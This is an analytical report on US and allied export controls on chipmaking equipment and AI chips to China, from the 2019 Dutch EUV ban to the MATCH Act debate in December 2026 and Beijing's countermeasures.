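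The House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants tighter controls, replies that Beijing already planned to replace foreign chipmaking machines with domestic ones. In 2015, well before the broad controls on chipmaking equipment, a Chinese state roadmap set targets for domestic immersion DUV machines, the most capable DUV type, by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The government's main chip investment fund has raised about $100 billion in three rounds, the first two in 2014 and 2019. The committee doubts that Chinese toolmakers could absorb much more money even if new controls led Beijing to offer it. It also expects them to learn from the foreign machines that Chinese factories already own. If they do, continued sales, like controls, could speed up substitution.

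Besides their financial effects, export controls take away Chinese factories' option to buy better foreign machines. Beijing could pay for research before 2022, but the factories still had good reason to choose the foreign machines.

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, and their world share rose from 1.3 to 3.2 percent. These figures do not show what caused the gains. Most of that period came before the October 2022 controls, although Washington had already restricted some Chinese companies, including the chipmaker SMIC.

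China's progress also varies by machine. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition tools good enough, or nearly so, for advanced chips, though they may be slower and their makers would struggle to replace all foreign tools quickly. Chinese lithography is much further behind. In October 2025 the committee wrote that China had not yet produced a commercially viable DUV machine, although SMIC was reportedly testing a prototype.

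A year later ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese lithography makers had made little progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). This claim also suits ASML, because it plays down a competitor. Investors seem less sure, as Huxiu reports that toolmakers' shares fell sharply in July 2026 on rumours of a Chinese DUV breakthrough, and again when the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT announced new technology.

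China makes far fewer AI chips than the United States and its suppliers. The committee cites a US government estimate that Huawei, China's largest chip designer, would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Another analysis put output of Huawei's most powerful chip at 800,000, thanks to a stockpile of memory components, but expected output to fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if those components remained scarce. American companies expected to produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025, many of them at least twice as powerful.

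Controls can therefore limit China's output now and still end its need for foreign machines sooner. They probably speed up substitution most in etching and deposition, where Chinese firms are already close to matching foreign ones and suppliers from several countries compete. In lithography, suppliers can expect a refusal to sell to hold China back for longer.

### Putting a value on security

These company figures don't measure any security benefit from the controls, such as delaying a Chinese weapon or making a war less likely. Even the gap in AI chip output is only indirect evidence of such a benefit, because some of the gap would exist without controls and nobody knows how much military strength a given number of chips provides.

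Alekseev and Lin try to infer the value of security from military budgets, assuming that the US government spends on its armed forces until another dollar would do equal good if left with taxpayers. From this they calculate that the United States values winning a possible conflict with China at about 2.5 times its annual GDP. The estimate depends heavily on which forces they count, and it falls to 36 percent of GDP if they include only one year of American and Chinese military spending and leave out existing weapons and allies. Because they assume the government has chosen the right budget, their method can't be used to check whether it is overestimating the danger.

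In simulations of export taxes, the United States acting alone improves its military strength relative to China by 1.7 percent, while China can gain 2.1 percent by taxing its own exports. If America's allies join in, the effect of US policy becomes three times as large as China's. Smuggling more than halves these effects. Subsidising defence production at home improves the military balance by 11 percent.

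The simulation helps explain why Washington wants its allies to take part, but not why they would agree. Alekseev and Lin assume that the rest of the world has no armed forces and places no value on security, so the allies in their model have no shared interest in the limit. Real allies care about security, but they have to estimate how much a control benefits them, while their companies report lost sales every quarter.

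## Agreed controls on chips and chipmaking equipment since 2018

To keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China, the United States had to ask other governments to accept losses for their companies. In 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which gave the Commerce Department broad power to restrict exports of goods that no international list covers. But Dutch and Japanese companies made many of the most important machines, and their governments had narrower powers and their own views of the danger.

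### The Dutch decision on EUV and the October 2022 rules

The Dutch government stopped licensing exports of EUV machines to China in 2019. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) attributes the decision to American pressure during Donald Trump's first term. ASML had never delivered an EUV machine to China, so it gave up future sales but no existing business.

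On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department went much further and restricted both AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. Washington had consulted its allies, but none had yet agreed to adopt similar rules.

CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains how the US equipment rules worked. Eleven types of machine are useful only for making advanced chips. American companies needed a licence to sell these to anyone in China, and Chinese-owned buyers faced a "presumption of denial", which amounts to a ban. Many other machines can make both older and newer chips, and American companies could sell these without a licence unless the factory receiving them made advanced chips, such as processors of the 16-nanometre generation or newer. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC could therefore buy general-purpose machines for its 28-nanometre factories but not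 for its 14-nanometre ones.

The rules for general-purpose machines depend on which chips the factory makes. The seller has to know which chips those are, and the factory may switch to more advanced ones after delivery. The rules also covered parts and expert advice, because otherwise a Chinese company could have bought the parts of a banned machine and learned to assemble them.

### Why Washington moved first

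CSIS gives two reasons why Washington did not wait for its allies. Chinese companies were already buying equipment as fast as they could because they expected controls, and long negotiations would have given them more time to do so. Washington also wanted to show its allies that it would not ask them to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself.

The United States could start alone because the eleven types of machine had no foreign substitutes. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace them on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had mostly avoided competing with the dominant American firms in these products because it would have meant spending billions of dollars on research for a small share of the market. With the American firms shut out of China, a newcomer could have had that market to itself and later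 used the experience to compete elsewhere. Foreign suppliers can therefore develop substitutes they don't yet make, so a government that counts only existing ones will underestimate the risk.

Giving up actual sales is more convincing than the promises of restraint in García-Alonso and Hartley's model. It could reassure an ally that wanted the limit but feared American firms would undercut it. But it would also give a free rider a chance to take those sales, and would not persuade a government that saw no danger. The US government was betting that the Dutch and Japanese governments mostly needed reassurance.

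### The understanding of January 2023

In late January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the controls. Some officials told CSIS that this was an "understanding" rather than a formal deal, because the governments still had details to settle. The governments did not publish the terms, probably to make Chinese retaliation less likely. CSIS's sources confirmed that the Netherlands and Japan had committed to stop their companies from filling orders that American companies no longer could, and to restrict exports of advanced lithography machines.

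The three governments reached this understanding less than four months after the October rules. Adding an item to the Wassenaar Arrangement's list can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. The difference supports the view that a few suppliers can agree more easily than many. But Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, also credits persistent diplomacy, detailed technical talks and the goodwill the Biden administration had built by working with its allies on sanctions against Russia.

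The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the new export control policy to parliament in March 2023. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* lists the policy's three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. The last two aims would benefit the Netherlands even if China's armed forces posed no threat, so the Dutch government could support some controls without sharing all of the US government's concerns.

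Japan announced its rules the same month. The three sets of rules differed considerably.

| | United States, October 2022 | Netherlands, 2023 | Japan, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | Eleven types used only for advanced chips, plus general-purpose machines for advanced factories | Advanced DUV lithography machines, in addition to EUV | 23 types, including machines for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection |
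| Is China named? | Yes | No | No; exporters need a licence for every destination |
| Parts and servicing | Exporters need a licence for parts, and Americans need one to help advanced Chinese factories | No matching ban on citizens' help; ASML continued to service machines | No matching ban on citizens' help; Tokyo Electron continued to service machines |

Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said his government did "not have one particular country in mind". Not singling out a country made the rules less provocative but left the important decisions to the officials who grant licences. In July 2023 Reuters reported that Japan would not review applications with a presumption of denial. A Japanese and an American company could therefore both need a licence for similar machines but have very different chances of getting one.

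Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, told the Senate in February 2023 that the understanding had three gaps. The allies would not stop their citizens from helping advanced Chinese factories, would not blacklist particular Chinese companies, and would not specifically restrict supplies to China's own toolmakers. The last gap could matter most in the long run, because a Chinese toolmaker that buys good foreign parts can help its customers do without the embargoed equipment.

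The allied rules were also slow to take effect, starting in July 2023 for Japan and September 2023 for the Netherlands. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch government did not extend its licensing to older but still capable immersion DUV machines until September 2024. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* reports that Chinese firms stockpiled these machines and now use them to make more advanced chips by multi-patterning, printing a layer in several passes to get finer detail.

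### What allied laws allow

The law caused some of the delay. The Wassenaar list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres, which includes EUV. Immersion DUV machines use 193-nanometre light, so they fall just outside that limit. The list also covers machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller, but its formula ignores multi-patterning, so it doesn't cover immersion machines under that test either. The Dutch government could refuse EUV licences under existing rules, but it needed another legal basis to restrict DUV machines.

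CSIS's survey of allied law covers the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. It distinguishes four kinds of control.

| Kind of control | United States | The five allies |
|---|---|---|
| On listed goods | Can apply to a single country | Can go beyond the multilateral lists, but none has China-wide controls on advanced chips, with the partial exception of Taiwan |
| On named buyers | Long blacklist that includes Chinese chip and AI companies | Germany and the Netherlands must use sanctions law; the other three have narrower powers than the United States |
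| On unlisted goods for a particular use | Covers making advanced chips in China | Mostly limited to weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| On services by citizens and companies | Covers help with advanced chips in China | Export-control law covers only help with weapons of mass destruction |

These laws fit weapons-specific technology better than chips. An official can use them to stop a shipment to a missile factory but may have no power to stop an engineer from repairing a machine in a commercial chip factory. The US government avoided this problem in its own law by deciding that help with advanced chips "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. Its allies did not adopt that interpretation.

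Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state require a licence for an unlisted item that may contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to missiles that carry them. The October 2022 US rules drew attention to China's use of supercomputers in developing nuclear weapons and missiles. CSIS considers this concern genuine, but suggests that stressing it also reminded the Dutch government that it could invoke Article 4 without a vote in parliament, where its coalition had only a thin majority. The regulation the Dutch government issued in June 2023 instead cited Article 9, which allows national controls for reasons of "public security" or human rights. Japan relied on a 1949 foreign-trade law whose aims include maintaining international peace and security.

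Neither country needed a new law to restrict the machines, so legal limits cannot fully explain why their rules came later and were weaker. CSIS does not settle whether poor American coordination or a lack of political will was more to blame.

Some allies have restricted help to China for commercial reasons. South Korea has used a law on industrial technology to stop transfers that would hurt the competitiveness of Korean firms, even without a direct link to weapons. Such a law can support a limit even if the government doesn't share Washington's view of the military danger. But it protects only technology that domestic companies want to keep to themselves, and toolmakers usually want to sell their machines.

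Controls on listed goods can also fail when production moves. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis cited by CSIS found that Japanese firms responded by legally making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea. None of the five allies has a meaningful equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule, which could have prevented this.

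### The H20 ban becomes a bargaining chip

Washington's decisions on AI chips later gave its allies reasons to doubt how much it valued the limits. After the October 2022 rules, Nvidia sold China slightly weaker chips that the rules still allowed. Washington tightened the rules a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with them. The H20's limited computing power made it poorly suited to training large AI models, but its memory made it good at inference (running trained models).

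On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 chip to China. In July the administration promised to grant the licences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction a "negotiating chip". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to China's exports of rare-earth magnets, on which American manufacturers depended. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Lutnick said, according to The Japan Times.

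The Trump administration also defended chip sales to China on competitive grounds. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* contrasts its approach with the Biden administration's attempt to hold China at a fixed level of technology while the United States moved ahead. Under Trump's "sliding scale", Washington would allow better chips as Chinese companies learned to make better ones themselves. Officials argued that Huawei would otherwise have its large home market to itself and could use the profits to compete abroad. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

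This is a version of the foreign-availability argument, so it depends on whether Huawei could supply enough equivalent chips. Rhodium Group doubts it could, and points out that China wants to become self-sufficient whatever Nvidia sells. A sliding scale could even encourage Beijing to support its chipmakers, because each improvement in Chinese chips would lead Washington to allow sales of better American ones.

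Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected that the administration had justified the April ban on security grounds. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had told Congress in June that controls rested on assessments of national security and foreign policy. The Democrats argued that the government had either traded away security or, if the ban was a bargaining tactic from the start, misled Congress. They warned that allies might "question our sincerity" when Washington next asked them to adopt controls. CNAS's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (2025) made a similar criticism and urged the government to say which controls were not negotiable.

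### Case-by-case sales of the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that the government would allow sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip for a 25 percent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips. Trump said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology and that controls should change as technology does.

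Under the rule, the number of a chip sold to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and the sales could not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the buyer had to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. The cap helps the United States keep its lead over China in the number of these chips, but if American purchases double, so does the number that companies may apply to sell to China.

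By 11 May 2026 the government had approved 879,868 of these chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that the buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon says have links to the Chinese military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. The Commerce Department replied that its rule imposed significant security requirements.

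In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the approved chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, after Beijing issued its own import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China in its next quarterly results and then stopped shipping them (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Beijing's reluctance to let the chips in suggests that Rhodium Group was right to doubt that China would accept lasting dependence on American technology.

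If Washington wants Chinese companies to depend on Nvidia, it has a reason to sell them chips while stopping Huawei's suppliers from getting better chipmaking equipment. But Dutch and Japanese officials would have grounds to suspect that the controls are meant to protect Nvidia, because the United States would earn money from selling AI chips to China while asking its allies to give up sales of the machines China needs to make competing chips.

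It is harder to show that the chip sales weakened allied cooperation. The Dutch cabinet's objections to further American demands, as Just Security describes them, concern sovereignty and relations with China and do not mention the H20 or H200. The Netherlands and Japan had also declined to match some American controls well before the H20 reversal.

### Why the limit on EUV machines held

The denial of EUV machines to China is the strongest evidence that suppliers can sustain a limit on a technology with great civilian value. It has lasted since 2019, through changes of government in the United States and the Netherlands.

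In 2026, Lutnick told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied ever shipping one there, or any part specially designed for one, and Gore-Langton reports that American officials offered no public evidence. An EUV machine is much harder to smuggle than AI chips, because it is about the size of a school bus, weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing. ASML argues that moving one unnoticed would be almost impossible, let alone running it without the company's knowledge. The company has an interest in making this argument, but the machine's size and servicing needs support it.

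The limit on selling EUV machines to China avoided most of the usual problems that arise when suppliers refuse to sell. ASML had no competitor that could take the sales. The Dutch government already had the legal authority to block them, under a control list that did not single out China. Chipmakers use EUV machines only for advanced chips, so the ban did not affect most ordinary chip production. ASML could still sell to customers elsewhere, and it has said that their demand offsets the lost Chinese sales.

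DUV machines lack several of these advantages. Nikon makes them as well as ASML, and Chinese factories use them for both ordinary and advanced chips. ASML already has customers in China and contracts to service their machines. In early 2023 China's leading lithography company was more than fifteen years behind its foreign competitors, but it already sold less advanced types of DUV machine.

European governments also disagree with Washington about the purpose of the wider controls. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) argues that they do not share Washington's interest in holding back Chinese AI, and that Europe even benefits from Chinese competition with American AI companies. In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that the restrictions proposed in the MATCH Act went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML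 sales*). The Netherlands had already restricted both EUV and advanced DUV machines, but it was refusing to extend those limits to a much larger part of ASML's existing business.

The EUV case counts against the simple claim that a large civilian market makes a limit fragile. EUV machines are essential to a huge civilian industry, but the Dutch government gave up only the Chinese part of the market, where ASML had never sold one. However, EUV machines had many features that made them easier to control, and this case cannot show which was decisive.

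Controls on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines cannot show whether competing suppliers will resist free riding, since only one company makes the machines. Controls on etching and deposition equipment are a better test. Japan restricted advanced models in 2023 even though its companies could have gained from American restraint, which is evidence of real cooperation. But the gap in servicing controls and the growth of non-American sales to restricted Chinese companies suggest that this cooperation was incomplete.

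## Pressure on allied suppliers from Washington and Beijing

The Dutch government licenses what ASML ships from the Netherlands, but the United States also claims authority over those exports. Until now it has mostly negotiated with its closest allies instead of using that authority. In December 2026 Congress was close to ordering the administration to use it. China, meanwhile, has given allied companies and governments reasons to fear complying with U.S. demands.

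### How an American rule reaches a Dutch machine

An ordinary export control applies to goods leaving the country that imposes it. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government may require a licence for goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on American machines. In 2020 Washington used the rule against Huawei. TSMC, which made Huawei's most advanced chips in Taiwan on American equipment, stopped shipping them that September.

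A lithography machine is usually linked to American technology through the chips that control its lasers, sensors and moving parts. Almost all chip factories use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, and most chip designers use American software. A rule that covers every machine containing a chip made or designed with American technology therefore covers practically every machine on the market.

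Under a separate test, the de minimis rule, a foreign product bound for China is normally exempt from US controls if controlled American parts make up no more than 25 percent of its value. Washington can lower the threshold to zero for particular goods, so that a single controlled American part subjects the product to US controls. ASML would struggle to meet a zero threshold because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego.

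In December 2024 the Commerce Department applied both methods to chipmaking equipment, but exempted exports from more than thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, reasoning that these countries could control the equipment under their own laws. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel got no exemption. The policy thus rewarded governments that imposed their own controls, but it left the gaps in those controls open, including the one on servicing.

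European governments defied a similar American claim in the pipeline dispute of 1982. ASML would find it harder to defy Washington, because it has factories, suppliers and customers in the United States, and the Commerce Department can fine a violator or cut off its supply of American parts.

### What the MATCH Act would require

The MATCH Act would in effect withdraw the exemption from any ally whose controls fall short of American ones. Its sponsors introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April. Both versions combine a control on machines with a control on buyers.

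The control on machines would require suppliers to get a licence to send listed equipment anywhere in China, and officials would refuse to grant one. The list includes every immersion DUV machine, whatever its performance, and several kinds of etching and deposition tools. Chip factories that foreign companies already own and run in China, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, would keep their access to the equipment.

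The control on buyers is wider. It covers advanced chip factories and any facility belonging to Huawei, to the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, to any Chinese toolmaker, or to a subsidiary or joint venture of these companies. These facilities could not receive any item subject to American law, even for making older chips. This would cut off more civilian trade, but the control would be easier to check because suppliers to the listed companies would no longer have to find out which generation of chip a factory made.

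The House bill lists fifteen Chinese companies in its opening statement, and the Senate bill lists five. This difference has limited effect because ten of the fifteen are toolmakers or their suppliers, and the operative part of both bills covers every Chinese toolmaker.

Both bills define servicing broadly, to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote advice. The ban on servicing may be the most disruptive part for China in the short run, because it would make it harder for Chinese factories to keep running the several hundred DUV machines they would still have under a ban on new sales.

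Within 60 days of the act becoming law, officials would list the equipment and factories it covers. They would start negotiating with allied governments at once and brief Congress on progress within 90 days. Allies would have 150 days in total to adopt equivalent controls. The administration could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the Defense and Energy secretaries agreed and the ally was already taking "concrete, verifiable steps".

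If an ally still had not adopted the controls, the Commerce Department would claim jurisdiction over the ally's equipment and impose them itself. It could also restrict how the ally's toolmakers use essential American components. If the ally adopted the controls later, Washington could lift its own. If the ally then weakened its rules, Washington would have to reimpose the American controls within 60 days of determining that it had done so.

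After the understanding of January 2023, Japan took about six months to bring its rules into force and the Netherlands about seven. Both would have missed a 150-day deadline but met the extended one. Those governments had already agreed to act, whereas a government that has yet to be persuaded would have to both agree and change its regulations within the same 150 days.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
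|---|---|---|
| Equipment categories presumed covered, beyond the core list | Three entries on the US control list | One entry on the US control list |
| When Chinese production takes a tool off the list | China makes it "in high volume" and to the market leader's standard | China can meet 75 percent of demand from the countries of concern, to the market leader's standard |
| What happens to an ally that has not aligned | Officials list the country and must extend US controls to it | Officials must first certify that diplomacy has failed and that delay would materially harm US security |
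| Incentives for allies | Officials must assess them | Officials must assess them; the bill calls a deal using positive incentives the "most sustainable path" |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

The row on Chinese production sets a demanding test of foreign availability. The Senate bill defines a comparable tool as one that advanced chipmakers outside China would be at least as happy to use, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision. A Chinese tool that was slower but good enough for a protected home market would not qualify. Both bills also judge availability as of the date of enactment. Read literally, they would keep a machine on the list even if China later produced a comparable one. Suppliers could then still be refusing sales when doing so no longer achieved much. The House version limits that risk to five years.

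The rule about allies that have not aligned may matter most to the Netherlands. In the House version, an ally's failure to act is enough to trigger American controls. The Senate version also requires the administration to certify that further delay is dangerous, which it could decline to do if it wanted to avoid a fight.

### Into the defence bill

For months, the act was one of several proposals for tightening chip controls. Reiners reports that it looked unlikely to become law until the scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. US prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed helped smuggle Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on 10 November that lawmakers and advocates thought the affair had made chip legislation more likely to pass.

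The scandal is an odd reason to restrict Dutch lithography machines. The allegations concern American chips that a buyer may have diverted, so the problem is checking compliance with an existing American rule. Nobody has suggested that ASML's sales to China broke Dutch law. The scandal helped the MATCH Act mainly by weakening Nvidia, the strongest opponent of chip controls in general.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Congress passes such a bill every year, so a measure included in it is much more likely to become law than a standalone bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the text includes the MATCH Act and two other chip bills, after Senate Banking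 Committee chairman Tim Scott approved their inclusion.

The measure's outline has not changed since April. Nieuws.nl's *ASML en de Match Act* (2026) describes a measure that directs Washington to press allies for stricter controls and, if diplomacy fails, to impose its own restrictions on older ASML machines and maintenance in China. It is unclear from press accounts which chamber's wording prevailed on certification and expiry, which determine how much choice the president has and for how long.

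As of 9 December 2026, Congress had not voted. The Business Times expected passage within days, and ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) said a vote could come that week.

Passing the act would not guarantee its enforcement. ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, Sebastian Reyn, told Dutch members of parliament that the administration would first have to decide how to apply it, and that the act calls for consultation with partners. Reiners also expects the White House to have discretion, and notes that Donald Trump has tried to protect both Nvidia and his relationship with Xi Jinping. An ally that doubts Washington will enforce the act has less reason to give way within 150 days. But a later president could enforce it, so ASML would have to plan for a possible ban.

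### Objections from The Hague and Brussels

Dutch officials have made four different arguments against the act, and they bear differently on why the coalition is under strain.

The most frequent objection is about who decides on export controls, and a government can raise it while still considering ASML's machines dangerous. In November the Dutch government called the act's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On a visit to Beijing, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said the Netherlands must make its own export-control decisions, according to the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online (*U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026).

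In early December, the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the act "extremely ill-advised" and also argued that existing rules and agreements made it unnecessary. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, made a similar argument. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) quotes him as calling the bloc's export controls "effective", with "no leakage".

That may be true, but it doesn't address the American complaint. The sponsors object mainly to DUV machines that ASML sold legally, and even a licensing system that works perfectly can allow those sales.

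A third argument is about whether the sales are dangerous. The Hague Insider's *Inside the Dutch lobby against the MATCH Act* (2026) appeared alongside a report that the finance minister, Eelco Heinen, had denied that ASML's exports would give China a technological advantage. If the cabinet believes this, it has no security reason to give up the sales. The claim is hard to defend for immersion machines in general, because Chinese factories have made near-frontier chips with them, but it is more plausible for the next few machines sold, since China already has hundreds.

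The last argument is that the act would cost ASML sales. Dutch lawmaker Nicole Maes called it "disastrous for ASML", according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state agency Xinhua summarizes Politico's reporting. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's annual revenue, according to Reiners. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

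The investment research firm Morningstar, which ABC News cites, gave a range of €5–7 billion. That is 15 to 21 percent of ASML's 2025 sales of €32.7 billion. But Morningstar also thought demand was strong enough for ASML to sell most of the machines elsewhere. If so, "disastrous" overstates the immediate loss. ASML could not redirect its service work, because the machines it has contracted to maintain are already in China.

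ASML has publicly opposed the MATCH Act. Boero (2026) reports in *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions* that the company fears knock-on effects throughout the chip industry. ASML's German supplier Zeiss warned that the measures would disproportionately burden European high-tech companies.

At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands. Several ministers raised the matter with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," Šefčovič said afterwards, though he offered closer coordination "on an equal footing". According to *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026), a German news agency report, the EU said it shared an American goal related to common security but objected to the use of coercion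 to achieve it.

### The sponsors' answer, and Europe's possible replies

The act's sponsors want equal rules for every supplier, so that an American toolmaker barred from selling to a Chinese factory, or repairing a machine there, does not lose that customer to a Japanese or European competitor that faces no such ban. Both bills say that controls should be aligned to close gaps, make evasion harder and "ensure a level global playing field".

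The concern that allied suppliers will undercut American competitors is a strong commercial argument in etching and deposition, but it hardly applies to ASML, which has no American competitor. In lithography, the commercial argument concerns the complementary machines. A new Chinese factory equipped by ASML also needs etching tools, and other suppliers get the orders that American firms may not fill.

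One of the two legal instruments Europe could try is the EU's 1996 blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain foreign laws. The statute has a poor record. The EU extended it in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, but the French oil company Total still left Iran that year because it valued its access to the American financial system more than its business there. ASML would face a similar choice, and its dependence on American parts would probably lead it to follow American rules.

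The other instrument, the anti-coercion law that took effect in December 2023, lets the EU answer economic pressure with tariffs or with restrictions on services, investment and public contracts. These measures would hurt European buyers too, and member states would have to agree that a dispute over one company justified them. Up to 9 December, the Dutch government was relying on persuasion. Jetten promised to "do whatever it takes" to convince his "American friends", and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left for Washington that day. The Hague Insider suggests the campaign may have come too late.

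The Netherlands' strongest threat would be to refuse to coordinate on EUV machines, but that threat is hardly credible because the country has its own reasons for keeping the limit on them.

### Controls on chips and on rented computing

The other two bills in the defence package concern AI chips. The AI Overwatch Act, led by Senator Jim Banks, would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips and make exporters report any sign that a buyer had diverted them.

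The two bills would bring American policy on chips somewhat closer to what Washington asks of its allies on machines. But the H200 belongs to the generation before Blackwell, so a ban at Blackwell's level would seem to still allow those sales. Congress dropped a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the 2025 defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

A company can also use chips without importing them, by renting time on a data centre abroad. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 on remote access is meant to close this route, and it extends American pressure to foreign cloud providers. Their compliance is harder to check than a toolmaker's, because a customer can rent computing power through a subsidiary or an intermediary and stop within hours, while a lithography machine stays where its maker installed it.

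### Beijing's penalties

China cannot force the Netherlands to make a sale, but it can retaliate, most effectively by restricting the minerals and parts that it supplies to nearly everyone.

In July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rules on DUV machines, Beijing announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. China produces almost all of the world's newly refined gallium. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its equipment rules, Beijing banned exports of both metals to the United States and warned companies in third countries not to pass them on.

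In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for several rare earths that manufacturers need for strong magnets. Reiners notes that these controls responded to American trade measures but also affected European companies. That October, Beijing went further and copied the American method, with rules that would have required a Chinese licence for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. It also planned to review sales of rare earths for advanced chipmaking case by case. China suspended these rules in November 2025 under a trade truce with Washington.

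The dispute over Nexperia showed how much damage a cheap component can do. Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips, mostly costing a few cents, for cars and appliances. Washington put Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, on its export blacklist in 2024, and on 29 September 2025 it extended such restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by a blacklisted company.

The next day the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions under a 1952 law it had never used before. The government said it feared the company's chief executive was moving production and know-how out of Europe. Court documents later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace him to escape the restrictions. The government denied acting under American pressure.

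Beijing responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged about 70 percent of the company's chips. European and Japanese carmakers warned of chip shortages, and Honda cut production. China let some shipments resume after the truce with Washington, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November 2025.

Packaging simple chips is a chokepoint, though it takes less advanced technology than EUV lithography. Other companies could do the work, but carmakers could not approve new parts quickly enough. The pressure also fell on an industry that had no part in the original dispute. This gives Dutch ministers a reason besides ASML's profits to resist a ban on servicing, and it makes German and French support easier to understand.

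Beijing has also used the law to threaten companies. In 2021, its commerce ministry issued rules that allow it to forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers unjustified, and let Chinese companies sue those that comply anyway. Beijing added regulations against foreign extraterritorial rules in April 2026. If ASML obeyed an American order to stop repairing a Chinese factory's machines, the factory might claim damages in a Chinese court, while continuing the repairs would break American law.

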